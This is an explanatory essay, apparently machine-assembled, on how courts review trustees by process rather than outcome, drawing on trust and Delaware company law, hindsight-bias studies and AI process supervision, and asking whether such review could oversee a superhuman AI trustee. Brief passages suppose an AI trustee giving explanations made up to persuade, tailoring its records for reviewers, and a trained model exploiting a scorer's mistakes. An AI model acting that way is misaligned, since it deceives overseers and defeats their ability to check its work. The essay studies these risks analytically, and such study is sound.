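# Reviewing an expert trustee by its process, and whether the method could work on a superhuman AI trustee

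## The task: reviewing a trustee who knows more than the reviewer

A trustee is a person or institution that holds and manages property for someone else, called the beneficiary. Examples include a bank that invests a child's inheritance and a board that invests the pensions of a company's workers. Trustees are one kind of fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Company directors, lawyers, doctors and investment advisers are also fiduciaries.

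People usually appoint a fiduciary because the fiduciary knows more than they do. Benthall and Shekman (2023) point out in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has time to train as a doctor or a lawyer whenever they need one. A contract also can't specify what an expert should do in every situation. So the law lets the expert act and gives the client a way to examine the expert's conduct afterwards.

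When a beneficiary complains, the judge who reviews the trustee's decision often knows less about investing than the trustee does. Judges handle this with process review, which means they examine how the trustee made the decision (what it investigated, what its reasons were, what it wrote down, and whether it was honest) and give much less weight to the outcome. Nobody knows whether this method would still work on a superhuman trustee, a hypothetical AI system that manages human interests far better than any human or group of humans.

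### Loyalty and prudence

The duty of loyalty requires a trustee to act for the beneficiaries and not for itself. English law divides this duty into two rules, which Brown sets out in *AI and trusteeship* (2025). A trustee may not profit from the position, and may not let its own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. Courts apply both rules strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Court of Chancery still made him account to the child for the profits.

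The duty of prudence requires care, skill and caution. According to the official commentary in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill based on the model Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee must check the facts that bear on an investment, diversify unless there is a good reason not to, and keep monitoring what it has bought. In a Californian case cited in the commentary, trustees lent money on a second mortgage over undeveloped land without having the land appraised, and accepted unaudited accounts. The court held them liable for the losses.

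The same commentary calls prudence "essentially relational or comparative". A prudent trustee does what other trustees in the same position would do, so the law expects more of professionals than of amateurs. ERISA, the 1974 US statute governing private pension plans, also sets its standard by what a prudent person who acts in a similar role and knows the field would do. The test therefore depends on there being someone comparable.

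### Harvard College v. Amory

The prudence test comes from a Massachusetts dispute over a $50,000 trust. John McLean, a merchant who died in 1823, left the money to provide his widow with an income for life. After her death, the capital was to go in equal shares to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. Risky shares with high dividends would benefit the widow but endanger the capital. *Prudence Perverted* (Dale, 2011) recounts that the college and the hospital offered to take the whole sum and pay the widow a fixed $3,000 a year, but the trustees, Jonathan and Francis Amory, declined. The two institutions then warned the trustees in writing that they did not regard manufacturing as a safe investment. The Amorys still put more than half of the money into manufacturing shares, and the rest into insurance companies and banks.

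By October 1828 the holdings had fallen 41 percent, to $29,450, though the companies had meanwhile paid more than $20,000 in dividends, which went to the widow. Francis Amory, by then the only surviving trustee, presented his final account. The college and the hospital wanted him to make up the loss.

The trustee won. In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Justice Samuel Putnam considered the supposedly safer investments one at a time. Government debt is worth only as much as the government's credit, which had been poor at the end of the last war. Land fluctuates in price, and a title can fail even after the most careful search. Banks depend on merchants, who can go bankrupt. "Do what you will," he wrote, "the capital is at hazard." Since no trustee could guarantee a result, the law could require only faithful conduct and sound discretion. A trustee should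 observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when they invest for the long term, and should weigh the probable income against the probable safety of the capital. Financial History (2024) treats the ruling as the precedent for judging trustees by the soundness of their decision-making.

The opinion also shows the difference between a standard of conduct and a standard of review. A standard of conduct is what the fiduciary must do, which here was to exercise sound discretion. A standard of review is how strictly a court tests whether the fiduciary did it. Putnam's standard of review was much laxer than his standard of conduct, since these trustees would have to pay only for "gross neglect and wilful mismanagement". A trustee could fall somewhat short of sound discretion and owe nothing. This gap between the standards allows for deference, in which a reviewer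 accepts, on stated conditions, a decision it might not have made itself. A well-known example in company law is the business judgment rule, a presumption in favour of directors who have no conflict of interest. Putnam was lenient because no prudent person would become a trustee if trustees had to cover every loss.

However, Putnam tied the lax standard partly to McLean's will, which left the choice of investments to the trustees' own judgment. The decision also may not have rested on the famous passage. The probate court had approved the choice of shares in February 1824, over the hospital's objections, and nobody had appealed. Putnam held that this alone settled the matter, so Dale calls the passage at best an alternative ground for the decision and at worst an aside.

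Later courts and legislatures did not trust such an open-ended test. New York's highest court ruled in 1869 that buying ordinary shares was in itself imprudent for a trustee, and by 1900 most states had "legal lists" of permitted investments. Anyone can check a trustee's holdings against a list, even if the trustee is much cleverer than they are, but the list also stops the trustee from using that cleverness. Financial History reports that the lists kept trustees out of shares that recovered after the Depression, while many non-government bonds never did. American law returned to the flexible test in the 1990s, through a new Restatement of Trusts (an influential summary of the law) and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which 43 jurisdictions had adopted by Dale's count.

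### Three competence gaps

The competence gap is the difference in ability between the fiduciary and the reviewer. Its size matters less than whether anyone else is about as capable as the fiduciary.

Usually the reviewer is a layperson and the trustee is an expert with peers. For example, a judge who has never priced a bond may have to review a pension manager's valuation. The judge cannot tell alone whether the valuation was sound, but thousands of other managers can, and some of them will testify. Because prudence is comparative, the judge needs only a fair idea of what competent managers would have done and does not have to know the right answer. Nearly all the law's experience is with cases of this kind. In *Amory* there was hardly any gap in knowledge, since Putnam could reason about mortgages and bank shares as well as the trustees could.

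A harder case is the layperson who must review the only expert in a field. An example would be a trust whose main asset is a chemical process that only the trustee, its inventor, understands. A court could not make the usual comparison, because no other trustee is "similarly situated". It could still question chemists from neighbouring fields, cross-examine the inventor, and give somebody a year or two to learn the process. The law has met such situations only at the margins, and there is some evidence that a test based on common practice handles novelty badly. According to Financial History, few trustees would buy unconventional securities when the Restatement of the 1950s defined prudence by the standard practice of the day, and after 1974 many pension trustees read ERISA as an unspoken ban on venture capital. A sole expert would have even more reason to be timid than those trustees, who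 had plenty of peers.

With a superhuman trustee, extra time would not help. No human could catch up by studying for two years, and no human witness could say what an equally able trustee would have done. The trustee could explain its decisions, but the reviewer might be unable to tell whether an explanation was accurate, so simplified as to be false, or made up to persuade. Comparing the trustee with prudent humans would mislead the reviewer. The reason to appoint such a trustee is that it decides differently from them, so its best and worst decisions would both depart from normal practice. There is no legal precedent for this gap between trustee and reviewer. Other AI systems might act as the missing peers, but a reviewer would then have to decide whether to believe them.

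### Fiduciary law as a model for AI

Several legal scholars have proposed fiduciary law as a model for AI, most with present-day systems in mind. Benthall and Shekman use the term "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds the duties its operator owes. They focus on companies that deal with clients through automated interfaces, and they advise designers to establish the setting, identify whom the system serves, work out those people's best interests, and then build for loyalty and care. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), looks at systems that companies market as advisers, therapists and companions. He argues that a system can create a fiduciary relationship through how it presents itself and the trust it cultivates, and that the resulting duties fall on the company that deployed it. He thinks existing courts could enforce these duties without new legislation.

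Li, in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), goes further and would give the AI itself duties of care and loyalty. She wants AI systems to sit on company boards as independent directors alongside human ones, because the AI systems might lack the personal ties that compromise human independent directors. She also warns that the AI's reasoning may be opaque and that a "super director" may dominate the board's discussions, both of which bear on review.

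Brown denies that an AI could be a trustee at all. He argues that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot answer for a breach, and that English law lets trustees delegate only to legal persons. He also thinks trusteeship needs judgment and conscience "no matter how advanced AI becomes". Not all of his examples support so strong a claim. In one, a court refused to hand a beneficiary a 46/80 share of a hotel company, because a controlling stake is worth more than its fraction of the total, and the trustees had to sell the shares on the open market instead. Brown thinks current AI is incapable of that sort of reasoning, but a control premium is a standard item in valuing companies. His argument about legal status is much stronger, although a legislature could change the law. Brown reports a proposal by Anselmo Reyes for AI trustees with human "protectors" to assist them.

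Legal status determines who is accountable for a bad decision, but not how a reviewer would recognise one. Under Marks's scheme, a human company could be the trustee and let an AI system make the decisions, and a reviewer would still be unable to interpret them.

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, is the only one of these writers who discusses superhuman systems directly. He mainly proposes including a legal standard in an AI's instructions. He imagines an AI adviser that is told to secure a comfortable retirement sum and makes its client rich on paper, in assets she cannot sell without wrecking their price. Telling the adviser to act as her fiduciary would add to its instructions what courts have decided about thousands of real advisers. Nay also tested whether language models could predict courts' verdicts on alleged breaches of fiduciary duty. A 2020 model scored 27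 percent, and OpenAI's newest model at the start of 2023 scored 78 percent. Those figures are now out of date, and they measured whether the models knew the standard, not whether they would obey it.

Nay argues that humans could assess an AI more intelligent than they are, provided that it interprets its goals largely through legal standards. He notes that courts give final rulings on technical disputes without mastering the science, and that investors employ advisers abler than themselves. He is right about courts, but the conclusion does not follow. A judge who knows no chemistry can decide a dispute about chemistry because each side brings a chemist who can expose the other chemist's mistakes. With a superhuman trustee, no human would have the knowledge to do this, and Nay concedes that people "cannot fully understand the decisions of superhuman AI". His argument holds better for questions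 that need little technical knowledge, such as whether the trustee had a conflict of interest or concealed a document.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An AI trustee holds a $10 billion fund for the residents of a region. In year 5 it moves $3 billion into a new kind of energy plant, relying on a forecast that no human can recompute. Two years later a valuation puts the stake at $2.1 billion, and the residents ask for a review.

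On paper the stake has lost $900 million, or 30 percent. The Amorys' whole fund lost 41 percent and the court still found no fault with them, so the size of the fall does not settle anything. The plant may be a sound long-term investment that looks poor in its second year, or a blunder that a careful trustee would have avoided. Assume that the law has already settled who must answer for the decision. The reviewer then has to work through these steps:

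1. Choose what to examine: how the trustee made the decision, or how it turned out.
2. Decide how much deference the trustee gets.
3. Set the level of skill it must show.
4. Get the record (the minutes, data, advice and stated reasons) and check that it is true.
5. Judge the reasoning without redoing the work.
6. Borrow expertise from advisers, auditors and other AI systems.
7. Test good faith, meaning honest pursuit of the residents' interests without conscious disregard of duty.
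8. Use results as a check, against a benchmark such as a comparable investment or decision-maker.
9. Act on the findings: approve the decision, remove the trustee or order compensation.

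## Why courts examine how a decision was made, not how it turned out

Under American trust law, judges may not use hindsight to decide whether a trustee invested prudently. Section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994) requires them to judge compliance "in light of the facts and circumstances existing at the time" the trustee acted. Colorado adopted the section, and the official comment reproduced in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* (1995) explains that trustees "are not insurers". Even a careful trustee will make some investments that lose money.

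New Hampshire goes further. Under its General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, courts look at the trustee's conduct rather than the return, and a return below a financial index is not evidence of a breach. Massachusetts, where *Amory* was decided, left out the words about hindsight. Its legislature's *Determination of compliance with prudent investor rule* only tells courts to consider the circumstances at the time of the decision.

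A federal court in Massachusetts applied the same idea to a pension plan in June 2025, in *Waldner v. Natixis*. The plaintiffs complained that Natixis, an investment manager, had put its own funds into its employees' plan, and that rival funds had earned more. "Prudence is about process, not results," the court held. According to October Three, a pension consultancy, the judge looked at how the plan's committee had worked. The committee received quarterly reports from an outside consultant, took legal advice, met at least three times a year from 2019, and kept a watch list of weak funds. The judge found one lapse, which was that the committee took more than two years to drop a fund after voting to do so.

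Results still matter in practice, because most of these cases end before a judge learns anything about the process. October Three explains that plaintiffs usually can't see a committee's deliberations until discovery, when each side must hand over its documents. To reach discovery, they need some sign that the process was bad, and poor returns are often the only sign they have. Defendants who can't get the case dismissed often settle to avoid the expense of discovery.

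There are three main reasons for reviewing the process: results are noisy, hindsight distorts judgment, and judges lack the expertise to remake the decision.

### Results are noisy

Suppose that a good trustee's decisions fail 40 percent of the time and a poor trustee's fail 50 percent of the time. A single failure hardly distinguishes them. If a reviewer initially thought a trustee was equally likely to be good or poor, seeing one failure should raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the trustee is poor from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 percent.

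A reviewer who wants to be more certain needs a long record. Say she accepts a 5 percent risk of passing a poor trustee as good, and wants an 80 percent chance of recognising a good one. Statisticians call these a one-sided error of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions she needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 152.5

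In the normal distribution (the bell curve), 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent and 0.842 to the 80 percent. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single decision by the poor trustee and by the good one. The denominator is the difference in their success rates.

The test would need 153 decisions. The poor trustee would average about 76 successes, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the reviewer would set the pass mark at 87. The good trustee would average about 92 successes and pass about four times in five. At five major decisions a year, the test would take about 30 years.

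The number of decisions needed depends heavily on the difference in skill. If the good trustee succeeded 55 percent of the time, the reviewer would need 617 decisions, but if it succeeded 90 percent of the time, she would need eight. The formula also assumes that she knows what success rate to expect from a poor trustee. If she had to compare two trustees using only their records, she would need about 305 decisions from each. The decisions must also be independent, which investments seldom are. If a trustee bought 100 different shares just before a crash, those purchases would be closer to one bad decision than to 100.

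Judges are not especially good at this kind of inference. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges, the junior judges of the US federal trial courts. In one problem, a barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90 percent of the time, and a properly secured one 1 percent of the time. The chance that negligence was to blame is only about 8 percent, though most people feel that it must have been. Workers are negligent so rarely that only 0.09 percent of all barrels are negligently secured and break loose, while 0.999 percent are properly secured and break loose, and 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.999) is about 8 percent. About 40 percent of the judges chose the right range (0 to 25 percent), and about as many chose 76 to 100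 percent. A judge who makes this mistake with a trustee will treat a rare loss as proof of carelessness, even if nearly all trustees are careful.

The noise argument is strong for rare, large decisions but weak for frequent, small ones. An AI trustee that made 10,000 similar trades a month would soon produce enough results to judge its trading. But the $3 billion energy investment in the invented case is a single decision, and its outcome after two years may not be final.

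### Hindsight distorts judgment

A judge who knows how a decision turned out can make two mistakes. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, even to someone who knows exactly what the odds were.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation. His doctor went ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success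 raised the rating by 0.70 points.

That experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of a case. Many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the decision succeeded than when it failed, a large effect by the usual conventions. Even people who said outcomes should not count rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

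Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied hindsight bias in a mock negligence case with 76 Stanford undergraduates. A city had to decide whether to pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter. Without an operator, ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood costing $1 million, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood, while others heard practically the same evidence at a trial after one. Of the planners, 24 percent would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the mock jurors found the city at fault for not hiring one.

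In one version of the trial, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. The warning had no measurable effect, as 56 percent of jurors who heard it found against the city, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't. The study is limited because the jurors were students who decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that the planners may have been too optimistic, in which case hindsight partly corrected a mistake. Even so, a city that made the choice most people thought reasonable beforehand would probably have lost in court.

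Professional judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Guthrie and colleagues gave magistrate judges a real case in which a trial judge had penalised a prisoner for bringing a hopeless lawsuit. They told each magistrate judge one of three endings to the prisoner's appeal and asked which ending had been the most likely. If hearing an ending had no influence, the percentages of each group that picked the ending it had heard would have added up to about 100, but they added up to 172. Among judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 82 percent picked that ending, compared with 40 and 28 percent of those told the other endings. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a similar experiment with 84 German judges.

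In a 2005 experiment by the same three American researchers, judges did resist hindsight when deciding whether a police officer had good enough grounds to search a car. About 24 percent of judges who did not know what was in the car thought the grounds were good enough, compared with 28 percent of those who knew that the officer had found drugs and a murder weapon, a difference small enough to be chance. The detailed rules on police searches may have made the judges reason more carefully. Process review may help in a similar way, because whether a trustee had land appraised is a more definite question than whether the trustee was prudent. But the judge still knows the outcome, and may find the same inquiry thorough after a gain and sloppy after a loss. Under Section 8, judges must disregard hindsight, but the bridge experiment gives little reason to think that telling them to do so is enough.

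Excluding results completely would also be a mistake. Baron and Hershey could call their students biased only because the students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew. When a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, Baron and Hershey argue, a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision, and it is especially useful if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* likewise argues that outcomes can help a court and that lawyers have concentrated too much on keeping them from jurors.

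The rule against hindsight is a bigger problem when the trustee is superhuman, because it excludes more of the available evidence. A judge can reconstruct most of what a human pension manager knew, so a loss adds little. The residents in the invented case can't recompute the forecast behind the energy investment, so the $900 million loss is a much larger share of the evidence they have. It is still poor evidence, because chance also affects how investments turn out.

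### Judges lack the expertise to remake the decision

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court refused to stop Henry Ford's company from expanding its business, explaining that "the judges are not business experts." But it ordered the company to pay shareholders a large dividend, because it thought Ford was holding back profits for purposes other than their benefit. The judges didn't need to be business experts to assess his motives.

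A federal appeals court took a similar view of pension investments in *Barchock v. CVS Health* (2018). Employees of the pharmacy chain complained that a low-risk fund in their pension plan kept 27 to 55 percent of its money in assets close to cash, far more than similar funds. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's dismissal of the case. As New England Biz Law Update reports in *ERISA fiduciary's 'duty of prudence' question of conduct, not results*, the judges saw no reason to treat an unusual decision as imprudent, and the employees had said almost nothing about the circumstances the manager faced. One lawyer commented that the court did not want to micromanage pension funds.

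Judges' lack of expertise doesn't fully explain why courts focus on process, though. Courts regularly decide whether a surgeon made a mistake by hearing from other surgeons. They could examine the substance of an investment decision the same way, and to some extent they do. Judges can't choose the best investment themselves, which is a good reason not to substitute their own choice for the trustee's, but it doesn't justify ignoring the quality of the trustee's choice altogether.

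Process review avoids only part of the competence gap, because judging a process also takes expertise. Anyone can count a committee's meetings, but it takes some knowledge of investing to say whether the committee discussed the right risks or hired a competent adviser. The judge in *Waldner* heard competing experts, even though the question was officially about process. If a trustee's forecast is beyond every human expert, the reviewer can't remake the decision and may not be able to say what a proper inquiry would have looked like either.

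### Does process review improve decisions?

Process review could be fair to trustees and still make them worse at their jobs. Psychologists have studied this by telling people in advance that they will have to justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or answer for its result (outcome accountability).

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Such accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in the process than in a particular outcome, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be reasonably well informed. A good court meets most of these conditions when it reviews a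 human trustee. Humans reviewing a superhuman trustee would not be well enough informed, and the condition that their views be unknown would also fail if the trustee could predict them.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list other experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into failing projects and better at estimating probabilities. But they doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, nobody told the participants what the evaluators considered a good process, so the participants had to think of reasons that any sensible person would accept. Employees usually know which procedures their bosses like, so they can follow them without thinking and point to them when things go wrong.

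Some evidence of this comes from outside the usual laboratory tasks. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information that their superiors and clients would accept over the most accurate information. A trustee might do the same when writing its records.

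The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgment when people could consider each piece of information separately, but found no such advantage in complex tasks where people had to consider the pieces together. Much of a trustee's work is complex in this way.

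The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to different kinds of accountability. Over ten months, participants answered up to 137 questions about the chances of political events, such as a North Korean missile test. The process group was judged on how well it followed a set of forecasting guidelines. The outcome group received the same guidelines but was judged only on accuracy, and a hybrid group was judged on both.

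Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and their lead grew with time. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who must follow standard practice have less freedom to experiment and learn from their mistakes. But the process group, who had to explain their thinking, shared more useful knowledge, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. The hybrid group was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

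These results count against a pure process test, but they come from conditions trustees rarely face. The forecasters got clear answers within months and had well over 100 chances to learn. A trustee who makes a 30-year investment has to wait decades for a single answer. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgment on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse. Chang and colleagues also admit that their process group might have done better with better guidelines.

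Trustees change how they invest when the legal test changes. *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2007) examines banks and other institutional trustees from 1986 to 1997, while states were replacing the old prudence rule, which discouraged shares as speculative, with the modern one. After a state made the change, its trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their trust money in shares and less in "safe" assets. The beneficiaries' needs presumably did not change when the statute did, so the old rule had been keeping some trustees from buying shares they would otherwise have bought. The study does not show whether beneficiaries ended up better off, but it does show that trustees invest with future review in mind, so a bad test will cause bad decisions long before anyone goes to court.

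Prat (2005) explains in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* how even an accurate view of an expert's actions can do harm. Imagine a fund manager whose clients believe that any competent manager would sell a certain share. Her own research tells her to keep it, but if the clients can see her trades, keeping it will make her look incompetent, so she sells. The clients end up with a worse investment. They also can't judge her ability from the trade, because able and less able managers all make the same one. Depending on what the manager knows, the clients may do better to commit to looking only at the results.

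The argument does not apply directly to courts, which look at a trustee's inquiry and reasons as well as its actions. A manager who could prove that her research was sound would have less need to conform. But a reviewer who can't follow the research can only judge whether the decision looks like what a competent trustee would do. This would push a superhuman trustee towards ordinary human decisions, and its beneficiaries would lose the advantage they appointed it for.

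### The same choice in training AI

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model to solve problems. They can reward the model for a correct final answer, which they call outcome supervision, or for each correct step of its reasoning, which they call process supervision. A final answer is easy to check but doesn't show where a solution went wrong. A model can also make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the reward.

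Early results were mixed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two methods led to similar numbers of correct answers on primary-school problems, but a model trained only on answers made more reasoning mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then tried harder problems, from mathematics competitions, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to mark individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and collected about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. They used these marks to train a model to score solutions step by step, and trained a second scoring model only on whether the final answers were right. They then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and took the one each model scored highest. That solution had the correct answer for 78 percent of the problems with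 the model trained on steps, and for 72 percent with the model trained on answers.

Despite this apparent success for process supervision, not all developers adopted it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model mainly by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it lists step-by-step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. The company had trouble defining a step, automatic marking was unreliable, human marking was too expensive at that scale, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Rewarding answers worked well because a computer could check millions of them. With that much feedback, noise is a much smaller problem than it is for a court reviewing one investment.

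Researchers became interested in judging the reasoning again when they turned to mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade whole proofs, starting with proofs that human experts had graded, and used its grades to train another model to write proofs. DeepSeek also added a check on whether the faults the grader reported were real.

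Lightman and colleagues' method of process supervision depended on people who could tell whether each step was right. They could do this because the competition problems, though difficult, were within the reach of trained humans. Most of what a trustee does is harder to check. A human reviewer of the energy forecast could mark only the steps she understood, and the mistake might be in one of the others.

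## Deciding how much deference the trustee gets

A reviewer who has decided to examine the process must next decide how strict to be. She could accept any decision that an honest and informed trustee might have made, or she could require the trustee to prove that its decision was fair. Her choice often settles the case because it also determines which side has the burden of proof, and that side loses if nobody can show whether the decision was sound.

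The company law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has the most developed scheme for making this choice. The state's Supreme Court built much of it in six decisions between 1983 and 1986, which Thompson (2025) examines in *Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court*. Lawyers often picture the scheme as a ladder, with the most lenient standard at the bottom.

### The Delaware ladder

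| Standard of review | Typical case | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Directors with no personal stake decide to build a factory | The shareholder must prove a conflict of interest, gross negligence or bad faith |
| Enhanced scrutiny | A board fights off a takeover bid, or sells control of the company | The directors must prove that they were informed and acted reasonably |
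| Entire fairness | A controlling shareholder buys out the other shareholders | The defendants must prove fair dealing and a fair price |

The business judgment rule protects directors who are independent, have no stake in the decision and have taken due care. The law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz explains in *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule* that a court looks at whether such directors informed themselves and acted rationally, and doesn't second-guess their decision. A shareholder can overcome this protection by proving that most of the board had a conflict, that the directors acted in bad faith, or that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The directors must then prove that the transaction was entirely fair.

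Enhanced scrutiny covers situations in which directors have no obvious conflict but may be tempted to protect their own interests, such as when a hostile takeover could cost them their seats. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court required a board that resists a bid to show that it had reasonable grounds to see a threat and that its response was proportionate. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the court held that directors who are selling the company must try to get the best price they reasonably can. This standard is harder for a judge to apply than the business judgment rule, because she has to know what a reasonable response or sale would look like.

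Entire fairness applies when a fiduciary is on both sides of a deal. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought the rest for $21 a share. Two UOP directors who were also Signal executives had used UOP's information to work out that Signal would still be making a good investment at up to $24. UOP's independent directors never saw this analysis. The court held that Signal had to prove both a fair price and fair dealing, which covers the deal's timing, negotiation, disclosure and approval.

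The burden of proof can determine whether there was a breach without determining the remedy. In one case about share options, the Delaware Court of Chancery required the defendants to prove that a fair process had led to a fair result. They failed, so the court found that they had breached their duty of loyalty. But after ten years of litigation the plaintiffs had no evidence to support damages or cancellation of the options, and the judge would not order either without it.

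A controlling shareholder can get more lenient review by letting other people bargain and decide. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that approval by an independent committee, or by a majority of the other shareholders, would shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff, though the court would still test the fairness of the deal. *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery case, involved a buyout in which the controller had agreed from the start to obtain both approvals. The court applied the business judgment rule without relying on the controller's expertise. It reasoned that the committee did the job a board does in a sale to an outsider, and that the other shareholders' vote replaced the vote of all the shareholders.

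### Smith v. Van Gorkom

Directors with no conflict of interest can also lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they decide too hastily. The classic example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about the sale of Trans Union, a company that mainly leased railway wagons. Trans Union had more tax credits than it could use. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, thought of selling it to a company with enough taxable income to use them. He was nearly 65, close to mandatory retirement, and owned 75,000 shares.

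Van Gorkom settled on $55 a share, or $690 million. The finance department had roughly calculated that a buyer who borrowed most of the money and repaid it from Trans Union's earnings could easily afford $50 a share but would struggle at $60. Nobody had calculated what the company was worth. On 13 September 1980, Van Gorkom visited Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, and proposed the $55 price himself. Within a week Pritzker's lawyer was drafting a merger agreement, and Pritzker wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday 21 September.

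The board met at noon on the Saturday. Van Gorkom presented the offer in 20 minutes. He did not say how he had arrived at $55 or that he had proposed it himself. Copies of the agreement arrived too late for the directors to study. Van Gorkom had not invited the company's investment bankers. Almost all the senior managers, who had learned of the offer an hour earlier, were against it. The chief financial officer told the board that he thought $55 was fair but only just, and that his studies were not a valuation. A lawyer warned the directors that shareholders might sue them if they refused. He added that the law did not require a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank gives its view of whether a price is fair.

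The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, and neither he nor any other director had read it. In October the board approved amendments it had not seen, which differed considerably from his description.

The deal itself may have been a good one. Trans Union's shares had closed at $37.25 the day before the meeting, so shareholders would get 48 percent more than the market price. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the whole board knew the business well. An investment bank spent three months looking for a better offer and didn't secure one. This was a weak test of the price, though, because General Electric's credit subsidiary was interested but would not bid unless Trans Union first got out of its agreement with Pritzker, and Pritzker refused to release it.

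The trial judge ruled for the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. It held that the sale was "not the product of an informed business judgment" and that the board had not told shareholders everything they needed to know before they voted. A large premium did not make up for the missing valuation, because the market price of a single share may not reflect the value of the whole company. The directors lost their protection because of how they made the decision, and the majority never found that $55 was too low. It left the fair value of the shares for the lower court to determine.

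### Whether boards became more careful or just bought paperwork

Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008) quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge calling the case arguably the most important company law decision of the twentieth century. The case showed directors that they could be personally liable for an uninformed decision. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, insurance for directors then became far more expensive, and the Delaware legislature let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. The casebook calls *Van Gorkom* the only case in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay for a breach of the duty of care, and says it is doubtful that a court would do so today on the same facts.

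Critics complained that the decision taught boards to buy paperwork. The court had agreed that the law did not require a fairness opinion, but one would have supplied what was most obviously missing from Trans Union's record. The banks that write these opinions also have poor incentives, since a bank advising on a merger often earns most of its fee only if the merger goes ahead.

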